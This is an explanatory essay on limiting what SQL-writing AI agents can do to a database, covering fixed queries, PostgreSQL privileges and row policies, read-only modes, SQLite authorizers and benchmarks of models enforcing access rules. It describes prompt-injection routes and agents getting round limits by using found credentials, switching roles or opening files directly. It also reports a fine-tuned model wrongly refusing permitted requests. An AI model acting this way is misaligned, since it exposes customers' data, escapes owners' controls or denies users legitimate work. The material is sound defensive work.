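Under the strictest option, the agent chooses among queries that developers have written and reviewed, and supplies only values such as an order number or a month.

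This restores the conditions that Su and Wassermann's definition assumes. The fixed text shows what the developer intended, and each input supplies one value. The agent also writes no SQL, so there is none for two parsers to interpret differently.

Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) presents a somewhat looser version of this idea. The server's seven general tools describe the available data; create, read, update and delete records; calculate totals; and run stored procedures. The owner lists the tables, views and procedures that agents may use and sets permissions for each. The agent sends a structured request, which a conventional program predictably turns into SQL.

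Microsoft deliberately left out SQL written by a model, mainly because of concerns about accuracy. Models don't always produce the same query for the same question, and complex queries are the most likely to contain subtle errors. Microsoft admits that complex queries are often the ones users hope AI can write for them.

The design doesn't protect records that the owner has allowed agents to delete. All seven tools are on by default, and Microsoft's short setup example gives anonymous callers every permission on a table of customers. The shop would have to switch off the deletion tool and leave `close_year` off the list of procedures. This is much easier than writing a filter for arbitrary SQL, because the configuration file lists every operation and every object an agent can use. For tighter control, the owner can switch off the general tools and offer only selected stored procedures, each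 as a separate tool.

Fixed queries also don't make an agent immune to prompt injection. The model in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' action-selector pattern is immune because it never receives the results of its actions. If the shop's agent reads the notes in an order, a malicious note can still lead it to call another permitted tool or look up a different customer's order. The query is then the one the developers wrote, but it contains a value they would not have wanted. For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest blocking the model's access to other users' data during the session, so that a query for another customer's order returns nothing.

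In the paper's case study of an SQL agent, the model writes its own queries and the code to analyse the results before it receives any data, rather than following the action-selector pattern. The program runs both and never returns the data to the model, so a malicious note in the shop's orders can't influence it. A malicious user could still influence the model, and because the model writes the SQL, the shop would still need a check on the query's parse tree or restrictions in the database.

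The drawback is that the agent can't look at the results to check whether they answer the question. It can still write a query, analyse the rows and draw a chart. But if it searches for "March" and the query returns nothing because the shop records months as numbers, the agent can't notice and try again.

With fixed queries, the agent can correct such a mistake if it is allowed to read the results, but it can't run a query the developers didn't anticipate. If the manager wants to know which customers who returned something in March have ordered again since, an agent with free SQL could find out in one query. With the shop's fixed tools, it might have to fetch every return and every later order and match the customers itself, which is slower, more error-prone and gives the model far more personal data than the answer requires. If the manager asks such questions regularly, the developers can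 add a query for them. If every question is new, somebody would have to write and review a query each time, and the agent would save the manager very little work.

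## Privileges enforced by the database

An organization that offers only fixed queries has to predict what its staff will ask. Database privileges let the agent write any SQL, because the database checks whether the agent has permission to use the tables, columns and functions in each statement when it runs. The administrator sets these privileges with a few commands and doesn't have to guess how a model might word a deletion.

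### How PostgreSQL decides

Each PostgreSQL session runs under a role. The shop's administrator can create one for the agent like this:

```
CREATE ROLE agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO agent;
REVOKE EXECUTE ON PROCEDURE close_year FROM PUBLIC;
```

The first line creates the role, and the second lets it read `orders`. By default, PostgreSQL gives `PUBLIC`, which stands for every role, permission to run `close_year`. The last line revokes that permission.

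Grants are an allowlist, so these lines don't need to mention deletion. The agent's role can't delete orders until someone grants it `DELETE`. In PostgreSQL, emptying a whole table at once requires a separate privilege, which the role also lacks. A table's owner can drop it, and nobody can revoke that right, so the agent's role should not own any table that it must not drop.

If the model now writes a deletion, PostgreSQL looks up which table the name `orders` refers to and determines that the statement needs `DELETE` on it. It checks the role's grants before touching any rows and stops with the error "permission denied". PostgreSQL would still require the same privilege if the model put the deletion deep inside a read, filled the query with comments or used syntax that no filter's author had heard of. If a procedure assembles the deletion as dynamic SQL, PostgreSQL checks the assembled statement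 in the same way. A parser mismatch can't occur, because the same program checks and runs the query.

The error is also a clear denial, which made the agents in Lian and colleagues' experiment less likely to look for another route.

The check also covers the trigger on `returns`, which deletes an order once the customer has sent everything back. A trigger's code normally runs with the privileges of the role that changed the table. When the agent records the last return for an order, the deletion therefore fails, and PostgreSQL cancels the insertion too. The rule holds, but the agent can no longer record these returns. To allow them, a developer has to give the trigger's code rights that the agent lacks, which creates a new way around the rule.

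A grant can cover individual columns instead of a whole table. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* includes an example with a table of user accounts, in which ordinary users may read every column except the password. PostgreSQL rejects the query when a user named Alice requests the whole table, but returns the permitted columns when she requests them by name. The shop could protect customers' phone numbers this way. It would have to grant access to the other columns individually, because a grant on the whole table covers every column, including any added later.

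Databases gain new commands over time, and a denylist lets each one through until somebody updates it. Privileges instead deny access until someone grants it. For example, the PostgreSQL 17 documentation lists a `MAINTAIN` privilege, which covers tasks such as rebuilding a table's indexes and locking the table. Ordinary roles don't hold it on other people's tables by default.

The tool must log in with the restricted role. Some programs log in under a powerful role and switch to a weaker one for each request, but PostgreSQL lets a session switch back. This is harmless when developers write all the SQL, but an agent that writes its own could return to the powerful role.

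### A scheme from 1976

The idea of enforcing privileges in the database is almost as old as SQL. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) described how people could share tables in System R, an experimental IBM database whose language, SEQUEL, later became SQL. At first, only the person who created a table had rights to it. That person could grant others the right to read, insert, delete or update data, and could also allow them to pass that right on.

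Passing rights on makes them hard to take back. Griffiths and Wade's rule was that after a revocation, everything should stand as if the revoked grant had never happened. The database can apply this rule by recording the time of each grant. In their example, a user X receives rights to a table from three people:

| Time | From | To | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A | X | Read, insert |
| 20 | B | X | Read, delete |
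| 25 | X | Y | Read, insert, delete |
| 30 | C | X | Read, delete |

At time 35, B revokes the grant to X. X can still delete because C also granted that right, but only at time 30. When X passed the right to Y at time 25, X held it only through B's grant, so Y loses it. Y keeps the rights to read and insert, because A had given X both at time 15. Comparing the times also prevents two users from keeping a revoked right by granting it to each other.

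Griffiths and Wade argued that a database can't settle authorisation when it compiles a query, because grants change. System R checked a user's rights at the first use of a table in each transaction. It kept the result until the transaction ended, so a revocation made after the check had no effect until then.

*The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University, describes the grant and revoke mechanism as essentially unchanged in databases about three decades after its introduction. PostgreSQL's grants still follow the same outline.

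Griffiths and Wade stated that they assumed nobody had borrowed, forged or stolen another user's identifier, and that they didn't try to stop authorised users or programs from passing data to people without access. An agent under prompt injection is an authorised program that passes data on in this way.

### Rules for single rows

A grant covers every row of a table. Suppose the shop grants its agent `DELETE` on `orders` so that it can delete test orders. If the model writes a condition that also matches real orders, the grant permits deleting those too.

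Row-level security can prevent this. The administrator attaches policies to the table, each with a condition that a row must meet:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY see_all ON orders FOR SELECT TO agent
  USING (true);
CREATE POLICY tests_only ON orders FOR DELETE TO agent
  USING (is_test);
```

The same mistaken query now removes only the test orders. The policy works only if the agent can't change the `is_test` column, so the administrator has to withhold permission to update it.

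PostgreSQL checks each row against a policy before it applies the conditions in the user's own query. Otherwise, a function in the query could run on a hidden row and leak its contents, for example in an error message. PostgreSQL may run a function before the policy check only if the function is marked as leakproof.

If row-level security is on and no policy applies to a role, queries from that role return no rows. This default is safe but can surprise people. With only the two policies above, the shop's website would get no rows from `orders` unless it connected as the table's owner or had a policy of its own. Ordinary policies combine with "or", so adding another one for the same command can only widen access. The administrator has to declare a policy restrictive if its condition must always hold.

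A query that targets hidden rows usually returns no error. In an example from PostgreSQL's documentation, a user named Alice tries to change the administrator's record, and the database reports that it updated zero rows. An agent in her position sees no refusal to work around, but it may tell the user that an order doesn't exist when the order is only hidden.

Policies are most useful when each person has a separate role. A customer-service agent often uses one role for all customers, so the policy must identify the customer another way. Developers sometimes store the customer's number in a session setting that the policy reads. This works when the developers write the queries, but an agent that can run any SQL can change the setting and see another customer's orders. To prevent this, the shop needs either separate roles or fixed queries in which the host fills in the customer's number.

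### Read-only as a setting

Read-only transactions resemble privileges because the database enforces them too. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* page says they block inserting, updating or deleting rows in ordinary tables, changing the structure of the database and granting rights, among other operations. Rows in temporary tables can still be changed, and the page describes the mode as a "high-level notion of read-only" that doesn't prevent all writes to disk.

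An administrator can make a role read-only by default, but the agent's SQL runs inside the session and can override that default for any transaction. Withholding `DELETE` is different because the role can't grant itself the privilege.

In 2014 a user asked why a role he had made read-only in this way could not change its own password. Tom Lane, a long-standing PostgreSQL developer, replied in *Creating a role with read only privileges* (Lane, 2014) that a single command would lift the restriction. He wrote that the setting might help against accidental changes but was "certainly no form of security restriction", and recommended privileges instead. When another developer offered a patch to turn read-only transactions into a security feature, Lane opposed it in *Why READ ONLY transactions?* because he didn't want to base real security on session settings.

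The setting is still useful against mistakes, because an agent that writes an update by accident will usually not have lifted the restriction first. *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a series on PostgreSQL's settings, calls it "a guardrail, not a sandbox". The series also points to a stronger arrangement, a standby replica, which is a copy of the database that follows the original and cannot write whatever the setting. If the shop connects its agent to a replica, no query will delete an order, although the agent can still read everything its role permits.

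Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes a read-only mode that the session can't undo. An administrator can lock a session for its whole duration, or all future sessions of one database user. Google lists MCP tools among the uses. The mode also blocks many functions with side effects, including those that stop other users' queries, which an ordinary read-only transaction allows.

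By default, a locked session blocks every function and procedure that the owner wrote in one of the database's procedural languages. The agent can't call `close_year`, even if a developer defined it to run with its owner's rights. The lock also blocks the shop's harmless functions until an administrator allows them again. If the tool requests the lock when it connects and the server is too old to support it, the connection fails, which is safer than continuing without the lock.

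### SQLite, which has no roles

SQLite is a library that reads and writes a database file from inside an application. Nobody logs in to it, so it has no roles or grants. Any program that can open the file can do whatever the operating system's file permissions allow.

The application can open the file read-only. It does this in its own code when it connects, and SQL sent over the connection can't reverse it. This simple measure is enough to enforce the shop's rule about deletions.

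Finer rules need an authorizer callback, a function that the application registers with SQLite. SQLite's *Compile-Time Authorization Callbacks* explains that SQLite calls this function as it compiles a statement to check whether the statement may perform a given action, such as reading a certain column or deleting from a certain table. PHP's *SQLite3::setAuthorizer* recommends using the callback for SQL from an untrusted source, such as queries entered by an application's users. The same advice applies to SQL written by an agent.

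The callback runs before the statement does, like a check on the parse tree, but it gets its information from SQLite's own compiler, so the check and the database can't use different parses of the query. SQLite compiles triggers and views together with the statement that uses them, and it invokes the callback for their actions too. SQLite has no stored procedures, so a procedure like `close_year` can't exist there.

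The callback has two weak points. The developer writes its rules as code, and if those rules refuse only the actions the developer thought of, the callback is another denylist. It also protects only the connection on which the application registered it, whereas a PostgreSQL server applies its grants to every connection. An agent with a shell can therefore bypass the callback by opening the same file with a different program.

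### Leaving permission to the model

A shop could also tell the model what each user may see and rely on it to write only permitted queries, an approach researchers have tested.

In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and Yang (2026) used questions about databases from the Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench collections. For each of 53 databases, they created several plausible roles, such as sales analyst, with rights to particular columns and operations. They gave each model a question, a role and the role's full list of rights, and the model had to write a query or refuse.

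A model commits a violation when it writes a query it should have refused to write, or uses something the role cannot access. The table gives violations as a share of all requests. A model that never refused would score roughly the figure in the first row, because that share of the requests called for a refusal.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuses (approximate) | 47% | 65% | 76% |
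| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.6% | 12.7% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (coder) | 33.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

Snowflake-R1-7B, a small model trained specifically to write SQL, almost never refused. GPT-5 did far better, but its 10.5% on BIRD means it still answered about one in six requests it should have refused. All of these models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so rates for current models may be lower.

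The violation rate overstates how much data would leak. In the BIRD test, GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations in each pass through 1,534 questions. In about 126 of them, it used only permitted columns, typically to answer a question it should have declined. A database would run those queries and disclose nothing forbidden, though the user might get a misleading answer. Nearly all the rest, about 69 queries or 4.5% of all queries, used a forbidden column, and a database with the right grants would have refused them.

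Fei and Yang also tried showing each model only the tables and columns that the role could use. This reduced violations for most of the models they tested. With GPT-5-mini, however, the number of queries for real but forbidden columns rose from about 69 to 144 per pass. The increase came from the model guessing names it had not seen, so hiding a column's name doesn't protect the column.

After Fei and Yang trained a small open model on examples of correct refusals, its violation rate on Spider fell from about 50% to 6%. But the model also began to refuse permitted requests, in 20% of all cases, and the share of permitted requests it answered correctly fell from 61% to 45%.

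A second model can check the first one's query. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) compared this setup with a single model that both decides whether to refuse and writes the query. They used the Spider and BIRD datasets with four roles per database, and scored refusals by F1, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of refusals that were right with the share of forbidden requests that the system refused.

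When the prompts contained no worked examples, adding the second model always raised scores. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 0.80 to 0.88 on Spider and from 0.70 to 0.85 on BIRD, and the weakest model, Mistral-7B, gained more. With worked examples, however, adding the second model lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on both collections, although Klisura and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

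Even the best-scoring arrangements made many errors. On BIRD, the pair of GPT-4o-mini models refused about 95% of forbidden requests, but more than a fifth of its refusals were wrong. Every arrangement was less reliable with longer lists of rights, and the pair's score on BIRD fell from 0.90 with short lists to 0.69 with long ones. A database enforces a long list of grants as exactly as a short one, although people may make more mistakes when writing the long one.

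Both studies used ordinary programs to work out which requests were permitted. Fei and Yang's program parses the reference query, lists the columns it needs and compares them with the role's rights. An ordinary program can therefore apply a rule about named columns exactly, so there is little reason to leave enforcement to a model. Fei and Yang agree that enforcement belongs in the database.

They still see a use for informing the model of a database role's privileges. Suppose a sales analyst asks which departments earn the most per employee, and the database refuses because the analyst's role can't read the employee table. The refusal protects the data, but the analyst has no answer and the agent may waste time on further attempts, as coding agents did under unexplained limits. A model informed of the role's privileges can immediately report that it can't answer, or find a query that the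 role is allowed to run.

None of these tests involved an attacker or an agent that kept trying after a refusal. Neither study compared a text filter, a parser and database privileges using the same agent and database, so readers can't use their numbers to rank the three.

### How privileges fail in practice

Most privilege failures come from how people set privileges up. The simplest mistake is to connect the agent as a superuser, for whom PostgreSQL skips nearly every check. AWS warns owners of its PostgreSQL server against this because such roles bypass row-level security, can read the catalogs that hold credentials and can end other users' sessions. For an agent that only reads, AWS recommends granting the right to connect, access to the schemas it needs and `SELECT` within them, and making the role's transactions read-only by default. Lane's objection applies to the read-only default,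 so the grants have to block writes. A restricted role would also have contained the AWS flaw that exposed the database's host machine, because the flaw affected only roles with the right to run programs.

Default grants are easier to overlook. An administrator may set up the agent's role correctly, only for a developer to later add a procedure that every role can run by default. PostgreSQL's documentation recommends revoking the default permission in the same transaction that creates the procedure, so that nobody can call it before the permission is revoked. The administrator can also change the defaults in advance, which is safer because it doesn't rely on the developer to remember.

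Code that runs with its owner's rights is a harder case because there is often a good reason for it. To let the agent record returns again, a developer can make the trigger delete the order with the owner's rights. The agent still can't delete orders directly, but it can now cause a deletion by recording a return. This is what the shop wants if the code verifies that the goods have arrived, but if the code accepts whatever the agent enters, the agent can have any order deleted. The database no longer checks the agent's own right to delete, so the protection depends on the developer's code.

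Code that runs with its owner's rights needs more care than other code. If it pastes the agent's values into dynamic SQL, an injected command runs with the owner's rights. If it finds tables through the caller's search path, someone may be able to substitute another object with the same name, as in the 2018 PostgreSQL case. Developers can prevent these problems by treating inputs as values and setting a fixed search path in the definition. An administrator can also query the database for a list of the owner-rights functions that the agent's role may run, which a person can then review.

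Views raise the same issue. In System R, a view ran with the rights of the person who defined it, so a user could see selected rows or averages without access to the table behind them. PostgreSQL's views do the same by default. This makes a view a good way to show the agent orders without phone numbers, but `open_orders` can also disclose customers' addresses to a role with no rights to the address table. A view owned by a superuser also bypasses the row policies on the tables behind it.

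Row-level security has documented weaknesses. The checks that keep keys unique and references valid always look at every row, including hidden ones. If the agent can choose the number of an order it adds, a duplicate error reveals that a hidden order already has that number. PostgreSQL's documentation also describes a timing problem that can occur when an administrator lowers a user's clearance and, in the same transaction, writes a secret into a row the user could previously read. If the user tries to lock that row at the same moment, the database may check the policy against the old clearance but return the new text. The administrator can avoid this with extra locks, or by waiting for other transactions to finish between the two changes.

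The database itself can also have bugs. In November 2024, PostgreSQL's developers released an update that fixed one, CVE-2024-10976. The server could apply the wrong role's row policies when it prepared a query under one role and reused it under another. An attack required an application that switched roles and reused queries in a particular pattern.

Finally, privileges restrict a role, and an agent may have access to more than one. A coding agent with a shell might find an administrator's password in a settings file and connect with it, much as the agent in the PocketOS case used a token it had found. Griffiths and Wade's assumption about stolen identifiers is hard to guarantee on a developer's laptop. The owner has to keep stronger credentials out of the agent's reach, because the database can't identify who is using them.

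### What a grant cannot express

A privilege permits an action regardless of its purpose. The shop's agent needs to read a customer's address to answer a question about a delivery. If a malicious note leads the agent to read the same address and send it to a stranger, the database receives the same query from the same role. Restricting the session to one customer's rows limits the damage to that customer, but stopping the agent from sending the address requires a control on the tool that sends messages.

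A grant also doesn't limit how much data an agent collects. A role with `SELECT` on a column can read it any number of times, and PostgreSQL keeps no running total of each role's reads. An agent may also be able to infer forbidden facts from permitted ones. Fei and Yang give the example of a role that can't read salaries but can read hourly wages and hours worked. They left such inferences out of their benchmark because standard role-based rules can't describe them. An administrator can withhold one of the columns, but only if they notice the connection.

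Privileges also don't limit how much work a query causes. An agent that is allowed to read `orders` can join the table to itself several times and occupy the server for an hour. PostgreSQL can stop a query after a set time, but a session can change that limit just as it can change its read-only default. The tool should time each query itself and cancel the slow ones. Running the agent's queries on a replica keeps them off the database that serves the website.

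A text filter can still help with queries that the agent's privileges allow. AWS considers a minimal role the strongest control and keeps its filter as a second layer, so the role limits the harm from any query the filter misses. Suppose the shop has given its agent `DELETE` on `orders` without a row policy, because staff need to remove real orders too. The database will then let the agent delete every row in the table. A filter that asks for confirmation whenever a deletion has no condition would catch the usual form of that mistake. It would miss other forms, so the shop should also keep backups that the agent's role can't access.
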